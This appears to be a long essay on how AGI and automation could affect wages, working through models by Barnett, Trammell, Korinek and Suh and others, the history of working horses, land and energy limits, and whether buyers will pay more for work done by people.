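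AI can count as labour in this equation even though computers are capital, because what a machine does matters more than its label. A second oven makes another baker more valuable, just as more capital raises wages in the equation, but a robot baker makes another baker less valuable, although both machines are capital in a company's accounts. Evidence about ordinary capital therefore may not apply to AGI. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) proves that, with constant returns to scale, the highest wage an economy can pay depends only on its ratio of capital to labour. It estimates that further automation would now raise average wages while lowering labour's share of income. That is reassuring about today's machines, but AGI would add to both the capital and the labour in that ratio.

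### Would investors build enough ovens?

An investor can buy another AI worker or more equipment for existing workers. Trammell models an economy where investors can do either, and where people and robots use the same equipment. Investors divide their money so that both uses earn the same return. In the equation above, the returns are equal when the equipment per worker is worth about 54 per cent of the price of an AI worker, assuming that both last equally long and cost nothing to run.

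Suppose each person has $100,000 of equipment. If an AI worker costs $50,000, investors keep adding AI workers until each worker, human or AI, has only about $27,000 of equipment, and the wage falls to 63 per cent of its old level. If an AI worker costs $5,000, the wage falls to 28 per cent. If an AI worker costs $500,000, investors don't buy any until they have added enough ordinary equipment to give each person $269,000 of it, which raises pay by 41 per cent.

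So capital may never catch up fully, however much people save. The effect on wages depends on the price of an AI worker relative to that of other equipment. If ovens get cheaper as quickly as robot bakers do, a dollar buys more equipment and wages hold up, but if software makes AI workers cheap while ovens and railways stay expensive, the fall in wages that Barnett describes can last.

### Priced out of their tools

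People could also lose the use of equipment because investors earn more from factories designed to run without workers. Suppose a lorry costs $200,000 and investors expect a return of 5 per cent a year. Leaving aside wear and fuel, a driver who works 2,000 hours a year has to earn $5 an hour for the investors. If fully automated factories return 50 per cent, the lorry has to bring in $50 an hour before the driver gets anything. Few drivers could earn that much, so investors would stop buying lorries for people to drive.

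Trammell shows how this can drive wages toward zero even with constant returns to scale and rapid growth in capital. In his model, one sector uses only capital and another uses capital and people. As capital becomes more productive in the first sector, investors move it out of the second. With capital's share at 35 per cent, as before, a tenfold rise in the return on capital cuts equipment per person to about 3 per cent of its old level and pay to 29 per cent. New savings don't help, because investors put them into the first sector too. Restrepo's model leaves out equipment such as lorries, so it doesn't account for people in his no-AGI zone losing it.

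A driver who already owns a lorry would be fine, but mostly as an investor. They could sell it for $200,000, invest the money in automated factories and receive $100,000 a year without driving.

This argument fails if technology that makes people productive improves quickly enough. The comments on *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an essay about how engines affected working horses, derive the condition for a similar model. If capital's share is a third, the productivity of work done with people has to grow at least a third as fast as that of fully automated work for pay not to fall. If the two grow by 2 and 10 per cent a year, pay falls by about 2 per cent a year and halves in 35 years. If the productivity of work done with people grew by 4 per cent a year instead, pay would rise. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) also finds that labour income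 can survive as automation becomes nearly complete, if technology augments people strongly enough or they get enough extra capital to work with.

The 50 per cent return may not last either. In Trammell's model, the automated sector can always double its output by doubling its capital. A real automated sector would also need sites and electricity, and its returns would fall as these became expensive. The model also assumes that both sectors make the same thing. If robots make phones and people give piano lessons, phones get cheaper as robots make more of them. Investing in phone factories then becomes less profitable, and pianos for teachers look like a better investment again.

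### When land and energy run short

Barnett thinks better technology may keep wages up, or even raise them, for many years after AGI is in wide use. But he argues that technology can't improve forever. Even growth of 1 per cent a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, investors can still add AI workers but not land.

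Something similar happened in pre-industrial times, when, according to *The economics of transformative AI*, land was the most important input and an additional worker produced just enough to live on. Hunger limited the number of workers then, but it wouldn't limit the number of AI workers, and Barnett expects running one to eventually cost less than keeping a person alive.

Suppose the amount of land is fixed and land receives 5 per cent of income, taken from labour's share. If investors add capital until it earns the same return as before, a thousandfold rise in effective labour cuts the wage only to about 59 per cent of its original level. Effective labour would have to grow about 150,000-fold for pay to fall from $20 an hour to the $8 poverty line assumed earlier. If capital were fixed as well as land, a tenfold rise would be enough. When capital can grow, a 41 per cent rise in productivity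 from better technology, or about 35 years of growth at 1 per cent, would cancel out the effect of a thousandfold rise in effective labour on wages.

Barnett's long-run case looks weak on these numbers largely because the Cobb-Douglas equation assumes that land's share of income stays at 5 per cent however scarce land becomes. Suppose instead that the elasticity of substitution between land and other inputs is 0.5, which means other inputs replace land poorly. If labour and capital both grow tenfold, the wage falls to 48 per cent of its starting level and landowners receive 34 per cent of income. If both grow a hundredfold, the wage falls to 3 per cent and landowners receive 84 per cent of income. In the Cobb-Douglas version, the same hundredfold growth leaves the wage at 79 per cent.

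During Britain's industrialisation, landowners' share of income fell while the economy grew, so technology more than made up for the shortage of land. It might do so again, but AI labour on a large scale would need an enormous amount of energy. With cooling, an H100 chip uses roughly a kilowatt. One for each of the world's 3.5 billion workers would use about as much electricity as the whole world now generates. A thousandfold rise in effective labour would take around 240 chips per worker, if each chip did an hour of office work every hour, day and night. Solar farms to power them would cover an area about the size of the Earth's land surface. Chips a hundred times more efficient would need a hundredth of that area, which is still a lot of land, though much of it could be desert that nobody wants to farm or live on.

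Barnett and Trammell disagree less about the theory than their articles suggest. Trammell concludes that if technology improves evenly, wages reliably fall only when returns to scale are decreasing and machines replace people easily enough. Commenting on Trammell's post, Barnett wrote that these were almost exactly his own conditions, and that he finds them fairly plausible. Trammell's case for constant returns, which rests on the small share of income that natural resources receive today, is stronger for the next doubling of the economy than for the tenth. (Smith's support for eventual limits on data centres comes from the same worry about resources.)

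### What happened to the horses

People who expect wages to collapse often bring up horses, as Leontief did in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983).

An economist in 1900 who judged by the past would have expected horses to keep their jobs, because horses had done well out of many earlier inventions. A horse could pull about 50 times as much on a canal as on a road, but people shipped so much more that demand for horses held up. Railways replaced long-distance coaches but created so much local haulage that the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. According to Brynjolfsson and McAfee's *Labor in the Second Machine Age*, the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million.

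Tractors, cars and lorries then replaced horses. Olmstead and Rhode (2001) report in *Reshaping the Landscape* that the number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and fell below 3 million by 1960. A farm horse ate the crop from about three acres a year. Feeding horses and mules took 93 million acres of cropland in 1915 but 5 million in 1960, as farmers switched the land to food and fibre for people. Most of the roughly 80 million acres of pasture that farm horses had used went to cattle. By 1944, tractors were also saving American farmers about 760 million hours a year that they would have spent looking after animals.

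Horses weren't outbid in the usual sense, although their case looks like Barnett's argument about land. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, partly because tractors don't need it. But a horse's work also lost value, and its stable, its vet and the farmer's attention didn't get much cheaper. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* gives the example of a horse that can plough one acre or haul 5 ton-miles of freight a day, and a tractor that can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing, and each acre it ploughs frees the tractor to haul 10 more ton-miles. If hauling those 10 ton-miles earns less than the horse costs to keep, the farmer is better off without the horse.

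The change was also slow enough to mislead people. In 1940, tractors already supplied about 65 per cent of the pulling power on American farms, but 53 per cent of farms had horses or mules and no tractor, and fewer than 5 per cent had only tractors. Olmstead and Rhode argue that earlier studies found little difference in cost between the two because the tractor was changing the prices of horses and feed. A farmer who already had a horse could keep using it while its market value fell. People could likewise stay in work for decades, as the handloom weavers did, while their pay adjusted to the cost of AI.

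*What about the horses*, a reply to Barnett, argues that people are in a better position than horses were because AI is an imperfect substitute for people. It says engines were better than horses by about the same margin at everything, whereas AI might do the work of 1,000 programmers but only two economists. Even college graduates are imperfect substitutes for other workers, with an elasticity of substitution just under 2. The reply also points out that people, unlike horses, can use new technology such as tractors.

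The first point doesn't protect pay for long if AI can do everything. In the example of food-growers and nurses, AI was an imperfect substitute in this sense, because replacing a nurse took four times as much compute as replacing a food-grower. That difference determined which job people did, but once AI was doing both jobs, adding more of it no longer raised pay. Engines weren't equally superior to horses at everything either, yet they still replaced them. People's ability to use technology is a stronger argument, since it is why farmers prospered while food got cheaper. It helps only as long as the extra output from adding a person to a machine is worth enough for that person to live on.

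The essay mentions a case that would worry its author, in which AI stops getting cleverer while robots improve a great deal. Moderately expensive robots of roughly human ability could then replace many workers without adding much to technology or total income.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee note that people, unlike the horses that tractors replaced, can own capital and vote. A redundant lorry driver may own shares in a company that runs automated lorries, or vote for a party that taxes it. Either could raise the driver's income without raising the wage. But many people would have only the vote, because capital ownership is very uneven.

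If nobody earned a wage, the owners of AI, land and power stations could still buy what AI produces, which answers some critics who ask where the customers would come from. Owners could buy yachts and more data centres from one another, and governments could spend their tax revenue. This spending would support wages only if some of it paid for human work.

*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) argues that even owning everything would probably not keep people secure. It compares them to the landed aristocracy, which owned most of the capital before the Industrial Revolution but lost its dominance within a century or two. The analogy may be right about political power, but it is a poor guide to rents, because industrialisation made land less important relative to machines and skill, whereas Barnett expects land to become more important.

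### Wouldn't everything be cheap?

If AI does all the work for almost nothing, even low wages might buy plenty. Machines have taken over nearly all the work that American farmers did in the eighteenth century, a change those farmers might have expected to ruin them. Yet AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* puts real income per American worker today at about 25 times its level then, and cheap food is part of the reason.

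This reply would work against a prediction about money wages, but the wages calculated above are already measured in goods. A fall to 59 per cent means an hour's pay buys 59 per cent as much of what the economy produces as it did before, after allowing for everything that has become cheaper.

That figure is an average, and the differences between goods are large. The table shows what an hour's pay would buy in the Cobb-Douglas economy with land after a thousandfold rise in effective labour. Land is assumed to account for 20 per cent of the cost of food, and capital for 35 per cent.

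| What the pay is spent on | Land's share of the cost | Amount it buys, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Other people's or AI's work | none | 100% |
| The average good | 5% | 59% |
| Food | 20% | 21% |
| Land | 100% | 0.1% |

An hour's pay would still buy an hour of work from another person or an AI, so legal advice, software and lessons would stay affordable. As technology improved, an hour of AI work would also get more done. But the worker could afford only a thousandth as much land as before, because rent per acre would have risen 588-fold.

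Energy and metals could also stay expensive if AI needed enormous quantities of them. Homes need land, although taller buildings can reduce how much. Growing some food indoors could save land, but indoor farms use a lot of electricity, which data centres would also need. People on low incomes spend a larger share of their money on rent and food than others do, so the price of the average good is a poor guide to what they could afford.

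Cheap hay didn't save horses when tractors replaced them, but *Learning (more) from horse employment history* concedes in its comments that AGI could lower costs much more broadly than tractors did. For horses, the equivalent might be cheaper stables and veterinary care as well as cheaper hay. People's remaining costs would then come mainly from natural resources rather than labour.

Land ownership would then matter more than wages. Suppose a household earned $100 in wages and $8.33 in rent from an average share of the land. After the thousandfold rise, it receives $59 in wages and about $4,900 in rent. A household without land receives only the $59 and has to pay its rent from that.

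## What happens to pay if some tasks still need people?

Restrepo and Barnett both consider AI that can do every kind of work. AI that could do only 95 per cent of it would fall short of AGI, but it could still transform pay, and the world may spend years or decades at that stage. Some economists expect workers to do very well then, because the few tasks that still need people would limit how much the economy could produce. Others worry that so many displaced workers would move into those tasks that pay would fall there too. The same model can produce both outcomes a few years apart.

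### One worker and a hundred units of AI

Suppose an economy has L units of human labour and N units of AI labour, which count equally in production:

output = (½L^r + ½N^r)^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between the worker's labour and AI labour. With one unit of each, output is 1, the worker earns 0.5 and the labour share is 50 per cent, whatever the value of σ. The table shows what happens when AI labour grows to 100 units and the worker's labour stays at one unit.

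| Elasticity of substitution | Output | Pay | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.96 | 99% |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 2 | 30.25 | 2.75 | 9% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 50.5 | 0.5 | 1% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the worker gets almost all the income, because AI is so plentiful that another unit of it adds almost nothing. But output can never rise above 2, however much AI there is, so pay can't either. With an elasticity of 2, the worker's share is tiny, but pay keeps growing as AI is added. At 10,000 units of AI, it would be about 25, compared with 2 in the first row. The labour share is therefore a poor guide to what people earn. Pay is highest in the row where AI complements people fairly well, but not so strictly that the limited supply of human work caps output.

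More AI never lowers pay in this table, because people and AI are the only inputs. If the economy also needs a fixed stock of buildings and equipment that receives a third of income, more AI lowers pay when the elasticity of substitution between AI and people is above 3. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, also finds that wages fall only above a threshold, and considers an elasticity that high implausible. That may be right for the machines we have had so far. But AI that could do everything a person does would be close to a perfect substitute, which is why wages fell in Barnett's equation when capital stayed fixed.

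### When AI moves into people's tasks

In the table, people keep their own work. AI can also take tasks away from them, and this affects pay differently.

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by complexity, which they suggest measuring by how much compute a machine needs to do them. Adding up a column of numbers takes very little, but walking over uneven ground takes a lot, even though people find it easy. As computing improves, the frontier of what machines can do moves up the ranking. Either machines or people can do the tasks below the frontier, but only people can do those above it.

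Let m be the share of tasks that machines can do, and K the number of machine-hours available for each hour of labour. A machine-hour gets as much done as an hour of labour in any task below the frontier. If the elasticity between tasks is 0.5, their equations give

output = 1 / (m²/K + (1 − m)²) and pay = (output × (1 − m))²

until m reaches K/(K + 1). From then on, pay is 1, which is also what people earn when machines can't do anything.

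| Tasks machines can do | Pay with 10 machine-hours per hour of labour | Pay with 100 | Pay with 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 70% | 4.7 | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| 90% | 1.2 | 30.5 | 85.6 |
| 97% | 1 | 8.5 | 266 |
| 99% | 1 | 1.0 | 85.7 |
| All | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Pay rises or stays the same as machines become more plentiful in the tasks they already do (across a row). As machines take over more tasks (down a column), pay rises at first and then collapses.

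Pay rises and then falls because automation has two opposing effects. Output goes up when plentiful machine time replaces scarce labour, which economists call the productivity effect. But the people who used to do the automated tasks crowd into the tasks that are left, which is the displacement effect. Once machines can do 90 per cent of tasks, each remaining task has ten times as much labour as it had at the start, and at 99 per cent it has a hundred times as much. Displacement eventually outweighs the productivity effect, because people stop being scarce even in the work that only they can do. Some of them then have to work alongside machines in the automated tasks, where an hour of labour is worth no more than a machine-hour.

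Pay can keep rising until shortly before it collapses. With 1,000 machine-hours per hour of labour, it peaks when about 3 per cent of tasks still need people and falls to its floor when 0.1 per cent do. Pay could triple as machines went from doing 90 per cent of tasks to 97 per cent, and workers could lose nearly all of it soon afterwards, so the rise might mislead people into thinking that automation was very good for workers.

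Making tasks depend on one another more strongly doesn't prevent the fall in wages. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with an elasticity of 0.2 and ten machine-hours per hour of labour, wages rise until machines can do about 83 per cent of tasks. Wages then fall by 85 per cent before machines can do 91 per cent of tasks. The stronger complementarity makes the fall later and steeper, but wages still reach the floor at the same point.

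The economist Benjamin Jones, writing for AI Frontiers, draws a hopeful conclusion from the first of these movements. A pound of corn costs about 10 cents at the farm gate, but a pound of corn chips costs about $4, because transport, processing and shelf-stacking still need people. If AI takes over some tasks, he argues, workers should hope it does them far better than people can, because AI that was only slightly better would displace workers without lowering prices much. He therefore prefers the outcome in the right-hand column of the table. He accepts that the argument fails if AI can do everything, which he thinks is still far off.

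The same forces apply within a single job. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, replies that employers may need fewer people. Whether they do depends, as with Russell's house painters, on how much more of the work customers buy once it gets cheaper.

Pay can rise for those who stay, though. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) considers jobs in which one badly done task spoils the whole result. When AI takes over some of the tasks, people have more time for the others and do them better, which makes their work more valuable. Pay also depends on which tasks AI takes. If software does an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the remaining work is harder and fewer people are qualified for it, so pay may rise while jobs disappear. If software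 does the hardest part of a job, more people can do the rest, and pay may fall while the number of jobs grows.

### Can investment keep up with automation?

A real economy would move down and to the right in the table at the same time, because automation makes machines more profitable and so investors build more of them. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and capital accumulation. Pay reaches its floor when the share of tasks that need people drops to 1/(K + 1). Avoiding that requires the stock of machines to grow at least as fast as that share shrinks.

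With the numbers they use in their simulations, the stock of machines can grow by up to 18 per cent a year in the long run.

| Yearly fall in the share of tasks that need people | Long-run growth in pay |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% a year |
| 9% | 18% a year |
| 15% | 6% a year |
| More than 18% | None, after a collapse |

Up to 9 per cent a year, faster automation is better for workers. After that it is worse, because there aren't enough new machines to go round. At 15 per cent, output still grows by 18 per cent a year, so the labour share heads towards zero while pay doubles every twelve years or so. (The paper gives a labour share of one in this case, which can't be right if pay grows more slowly than output.)

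These growth rates are very high because a machine in the simulations can produce half its own value in a year, before subtracting wear. If the return on machines were lower, investors would build fewer of them, and slower automation would be enough to make pay collapse.

The table's results also depend on the assumption that there is always some harder task left for people. In Korinek and Suh's models, wages can rise forever if complexity has no limit and enough of the work is very complex, but if there is a limit, machines eventually can do everything people can and wages collapse, however much people save. A limit seems more plausible, since a brain has finite computing power and can't do infinitely complex work.

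They simulate machines becoming able to do every task after 20 years and after five. In both cases, pay collapses before machines reach that point, after about three years in the five-year case. In another simulation, AI quickly takes over a large share of work but leaves a long tail of hard tasks. Pay collapses, then starts to recover around year 9, once investors have built enough machines to make labour scarce again. If a government slowed automation from year 14 in the 20-year case, wages would keep growing, but the economy would eventually produce only a small fraction of what it could have.

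With Korinek and Suh's starting values, the collapse leaves pay 64 per cent below where it began. A wage of $20 an hour would become about $7, a little below the $8 poverty line assumed earlier. If AI also speeds up research, better technology can raise pay again afterwards. But scarce land or minerals make the outcome worse for workers. If 10 per cent of income goes to the owners of these resources, pay peaks after about ten years and reaches the floor after 25, even when tasks never run out and only 1 per cent of those remaining are automated each year.

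These results assume that all workers are equally able, but Korinek and Suh also consider people who differ in the hardest task they can do. Anyone whose limit is below the frontier earns only what a machine earns, while a shrinking group above it may earn more and more. Average pay could then hold up for a long time while most people's pay collapsed. This is close to Russell's 2019 prediction, which made an exception for people who could compete for the remaining highly skilled jobs.

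### Does a falling labour share mean falling pay?

Machines have taken over most tasks so far, but people still earn most of the income. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that machines did 33 per cent of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023, while capital's share of income rose only from 35 to 42 per cent. The task figures are rough, because they come from asking ChatGPT to list tasks and judge how far each was automated in different years. But the pattern fits an economy in which tasks are strong complements. Machines improved at their tasks much faster than people did at theirs, which made the machines' output cheap and left most of the income with the people doing the remaining tasks.

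Jones and Tonetti simulate three futures, using an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. If 3 per cent of tasks always need people, labour's share of income eventually rises to 100 per cent, but economic growth slows to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, which they put at 0.5 per cent a year. If machines eventually do everything, labour's share falls to zero. If the human share of tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, labour's share stays at about 64 per cent. When automation continues at its historical pace, growth is almost the same in all three futures for the next 75 years, so we can't use today's growth figures to work out which one we are heading for.

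Workers can gain from a smaller labour share if output per hour rises enough. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, David Autor and B.N. Kausik estimate that further automation would raise average wages in the United States, Japan and ten European countries. For the United States, they find that a 1 per cent fall in labour's share of income, say from 60 to 59.4 per cent, raises wages by 2.4 per cent. They attribute about 16 per cent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share.

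We can learn little about AGI from this. In their equations, pay is zero when the labour share is zero, so at some point a lower share must start to reduce pay. They find only that the twelve countries hadn't reached that point by the end of the data, between 2019 and 2021. Their estimated elasticities between capital and labour, 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for the other countries, also come from a time when machines still needed people. A machine that could replace people completely would change those elasticities. They also note that if the labour share falls because companies gain market power, wages fall too.

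The size of the effect is doubtful too. When the elasticity is close to one, their formula comes down to roughly

labour share × ln(capital per hour worked) − 1.

A labour share of 0.62 and $250 of capital per hour worked give 2.4, the same as the American estimate. If we count the same capital in thousands of dollars, it becomes 0.25, whose logarithm is negative, and the result is −1.9, which would mean that a lower labour share reduces pay. A real effect can't depend on the choice of unit, so the estimate for the twelve countries deserves little weight. American pay still rose over a period in which labour's share fell.

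### If AI can't do physical work

AI may replace people in office work long before it replaces them in physical work. According to Moravec's paradox, tasks that people find easy, such as picking up a cup, often take far more computing than tasks they find hard, such as algebra. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) adds the paradox to Restrepo's model of full automation by assuming that no amount of compute can replace people in some essential physical tasks.

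Suppose output is the square root of the product of mental and physical work. Once AI does all the mental work and people do all the physical work, people always receive half of income. Quadrupling compute also doubles their pay. Programmers would have to retrain as electricians or carers, but workers as a group would do very well.

People's share of income stays at half only if the elasticity of substitution between mental and physical work is one. If it were 2, their share would fall towards zero even if they kept every physical job, as in the first table, though their pay would keep rising. If it were 0.5, they would end up with nearly all the income, but their pay would stop growing.

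People also have to keep the physical work. In Bara's numerical example, AI can do physical tasks, but they take ten million times as much compute as mental ones. With compute growing by about 22 per cent a year, AI takes over mental work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. But the estimates he cites range from a hundred to ten million times as much compute. At a hundred times, AI would take over physical work about 23 years after mental work. If compute also grew 2.5-fold a year, the recent pace for newly added AI computing power, the gap would be five years.

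The economist Brian Albrecht argues in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that labour's share can reach zero only under extreme assumptions. Either capital must replace people perfectly in everything, or investors must always find another machine worth buying. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value each year, mostly through obsolescence, and savers want a return of 3 per cent, every new machine must earn more than 33 per cent a year, forever. Otherwise investors eventually stop adding machines, and capital's share might settle at 70 or 80 per cent.

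Albrecht is probably right that labour's share of income is unlikely to be exactly zero, but pay can drop below the poverty line while that share is still positive. He writes that perfect substitution would make labour worthless, but the worker in the last row of the first table still earns 0.5, because a unit of AI adds that much.

Machine obsolescence protects labour's share of income but may hurt pay. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, machines lose 10 per cent of their value each year, and pay collapses if the share of tasks that need people shrinks by more than 18 per cent a year. If machines lost 30 per cent of their value each year, investors would accumulate them more slowly, and pay would collapse once that share shrank by more than 8 per cent a year.

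### Which bottlenecks are likely to last?

Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), written after a talk by Charles Jones, lists tasks that Jones expects to need people for several decades. They include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and negotiating a delicate business deal. The post predicts that by about 2030 AI will be better than people at whichever of these tasks economic growth depends on.

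Bottlenecks that consist only of thinking look weak. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that computers can invert matrices at lightning speed, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. AI agents already make many decisions of this kind, and by late 2026 they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. It is hard to see why choosing the next step, or planning a negotiation, should need people for decades. (The other side may prefer to deal with a person, but that is a matter of what buyers want.)

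Rewiring an old building is a better candidate, because every building is different and the work has to be done by hand. Bayesian Investor argues that robots' software now mainly needs more data and compute, and that the remaining hardware problems are ordinary engineering. Even so, 2030 seems too early for robots to do most physical work. Humanoid robots are still in early production. If factories made a million capable ones in one year and doubled production every year after that, they would take ten years to reach a billion a year. Physical work could plausibly protect many people's pay into the 2030s, and perhaps longer.

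Organisations also take time to change. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told a machine-learning conference in July that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, because using AI in the real world depends on much more than its capabilities. That is a good reason to expect the share of tasks that need people to shrink more slowly than test results suggest. In Korinek and Suh's model, a slower decline gives investors time to build machines and can make wages rise instead of collapse, though it doesn't permanently reserve any particular task for people.

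High pay for the tasks that still need people also gives companies a reason to automate them. Dizikes (2026), in *Study: Firms often use automation to control certain workers' wages*, reports that American firms since 1980 have often automated the work of people who earned more than similar workers elsewhere. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that improve as they gather data. When tasks in the model complement one another, which is also what makes the last human tasks valuable, investors direct more capital to the tasks for which machines have the least data, and machines eventually do everything. When tasks can easily replace one another, automation may get stuck on a small set of them.

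Some bottlenecks may last without helping workers. Bayesian Investor expects growth after 2030 to run into limits such as energy, which would raise the incomes of people who own power stations.

Pay also depends on how much human work is left. Korinek and Suh's simulations start with 4.6 machine-hours per hour of labour. If that number grew by 5 per cent a year for ten years, pay would be at the floor unless at least 12 per cent of tasks still needed people. If it grew by 18 per cent a year, 4 per cent of tasks would be enough to keep pay above the floor. Most displaced workers would also have to be able to learn those tasks.

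## Would customers pay more because a person does the work?

A bottleneck task protects people's pay only until a machine can do it. Human-supplied work, which buyers value partly because a person does it, might protect pay for longer. A robot may one day dance better than any ballerina, but it still won't be human, and factories can't add to the supply of human dancers as they can to the supply of robots. If enough buyers care that a person does the work, human work will stay scarce however capable AI becomes.

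### The relational sector

*What will be scarce?* (2026), by Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, gives a detailed version of this argument. His "relational sector" is the part of the economy where a person's involvement is part of what customers pay for. It includes teachers, nurses, therapists, childcare workers and hotel staff as well as artists.

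A job can survive even if only part of it is relational. In a June 2026 discussion with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Imas described a doctor who leaves every task to AI except telling patients their diagnosis and supporting them. The doctor still has a job if patients will pay extra for a person to do this part.

Imas expects AI to do to most goods what machines did to food. In 1900 about 40 per cent of American workers farmed; fewer than 2 per cent do now. Food became cheap, and because people could eat only so much, they spent the savings on other things, increasingly services. Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, whom he cites, attribute over three-quarters of such shifts to rising incomes and the rest to changing prices. Richer people already buy more human attention. In 2022 the top fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth overall, and the gap was much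 wider for eating out, entertainment and education.

He accepts that labour's share of income may fall, and claims only that human work will remain a substantial part of rich economies. He worries more about poorer countries, which have grown by making commodities for rich ones.

Russell partly agrees, since he expects most people to move into interpersonal services. In McKinsey Global Institute's *How to ensure artificial intelligence benefits society*, he accepts that machines can simulate empathy, but says that what he values is "that you actually care, not that you appear to care".

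### Five per cent of a much larger economy

Suppose today's output is 100, of which workers receive 60. If output grows twentyfold to 2,000 and buyers spend 5 per cent of it on human-supplied work, they spend 100. That equals the whole of today's output. If all of it goes to the same number of workers as today, average pay rises by two-thirds. (An hour of somebody else's care would still cost an hour's pay, so the gain is in what people can buy from machines.)

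The table shows total pay for other combinations. Anything below 60 is a fall.

| Share of output spent on human-supplied work | Output doubles | Output grows 5-fold | Output grows 20-fold | Output grows 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 1.2 | 3 | 12 | 60 |
| 5% | 10 | 25 | 100 | 500 |
| 30% | 60 | 150 | 600 | 3,000 |

Workers could therefore be paid well even if the labour share were close to zero, but only after enormous growth. If AI replaced people in all other work when output had only doubled, buyers would have to spend 30 per cent of that output on work done by people just to keep total pay where it is.

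Some of the money also goes to landlords and suppliers. If workers get 60 per cent of what customers spend, as in the economy as a whole, then the 100 in the twentyfold case falls to 60 and the average worker gains nothing.

Wage earners can't be the only buyers of human-supplied work. If workers earn 100 in total and spend 5 per cent of it on one another's services, the other 95 has to come from people with income from capital, or from governments that tax them. If those other buyers spent only 1 per cent of their income on human-supplied work, total pay would be about 21, roughly a third of today's.

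Patel thinks very rich people may spend too little. He says Mark Zuckerberg hires martial arts instructors but keeps most of his wealth in Meta, where it pays for more data centres. If capital owners in the twentyfold economy reinvested half their income, and everyone spent 5 per cent of the rest of their money on human-supplied work, total pay would be about 51.

Trammell, who took part in the same discussion, added that people who never tire of accumulating capital will save the most and so may end up with most of the wealth. Imas replied that the rich industrialists of the past eventually built libraries, and that lower returns would encourage people to spend. But he had no answer to the objection that a few people who kept saving could own almost everything.

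### Why Trammell expects the share to shrink

Trammell begins by making the case for human work stronger. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he supposes that a person's satisfaction is

10 × (1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L),

where K is the amount of machine-made goods they have and L is the amount of human-supplied work. Machines can provide up to ten times as much satisfaction as people can, and nobody needs human work to live well. But each extra machine-made good adds less than the one before, and prices follow what the last unit adds. With L fixed at 1, the labour share is 9 per cent when K is 1, 52 per cent when K is 5 and 99 per cent when K is 10. So even a mild preference for human work can give workers nearly all the income, if machines only make more of the same things.

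Trammell doesn't expect customers to pay more for human work, because he thinks AI will keep inventing new things worth buying. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would one day have all the horses, cheese and yurts they could want, and would spend everything else on singers. Today we spend almost nothing on singers, mostly because we buy new goods such as cars and phones. Similarly, Coca-Cola's original drink is still the only real Coke, but its share of American soda sales has fallen from over 50 per cent in 1940 to less than 20 per cent now.

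This is where Trammell and Imas disagree most. Imas predicts what everyone will buy later from what rich people buy today. In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell objects that the rich have probably spent more than the poor on human-made luxuries since the Dark Ages. We are hundreds of times richer than people were then, yet the share we spend on human performers is still about zero. The 0.6 per cent in the table is roughly his upper limit for the share of American output that goes to wages in arts, entertainment and recreation.

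Imas thinks performers are the wrong comparison because teaching, care and hospitality are much larger sectors. He is right about their size, but there is no historical evidence on whether people would have chosen human teachers and nurses over equally good machines, because no such machines existed.

Human-supplied work also competes for the customer's time, and Trammell thinks this could push the work's value to zero or below. Some people prefer a driverless taxi even if a human driver would work for free, just as most of us wouldn't ride a slow, bumpy horse to work even if it were free. If AI entertainment became good enough, going to a merely pleasant human concert would waste an evening better spent on the AI entertainment.

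Rich people who want something rare can also buy natural beaches or historical artefacts, or compete to own the best rocket company.

### What people pay when they know who made it

People often say they would pay more for human work, but they behave differently when they have to pay. In a survey for *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 per cent of respondents said they would pay more for creative work made by a person than for work made by AI. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 people the beginning of a short story, labelled as written by either a person or an AI. Those who saw the AI label rated the story lower, but they spent as long reading it as the others and offered as much money and effort to finish reading it. Almost 40 per cent said afterwards that they would have paid less for a story written by AI, according to Stuff (2025).

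Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) ran the most thorough recent test, reported in *Creative destruction*, with three studies and 1,025 participants. Some participants designed simple computer games by instructing an AI coding agent, while AI designed other games without a human. In the first study, players would pay an average of 47 cents to play an AI-designed game for a minute or so instead of a plain version, and 37 cents for one designed by a person. Players would also pay more for the AI's games than for those designed by 180 game developers, graphic designers and content creators, who had expected their games to fetch 17 cents more than the AI's.

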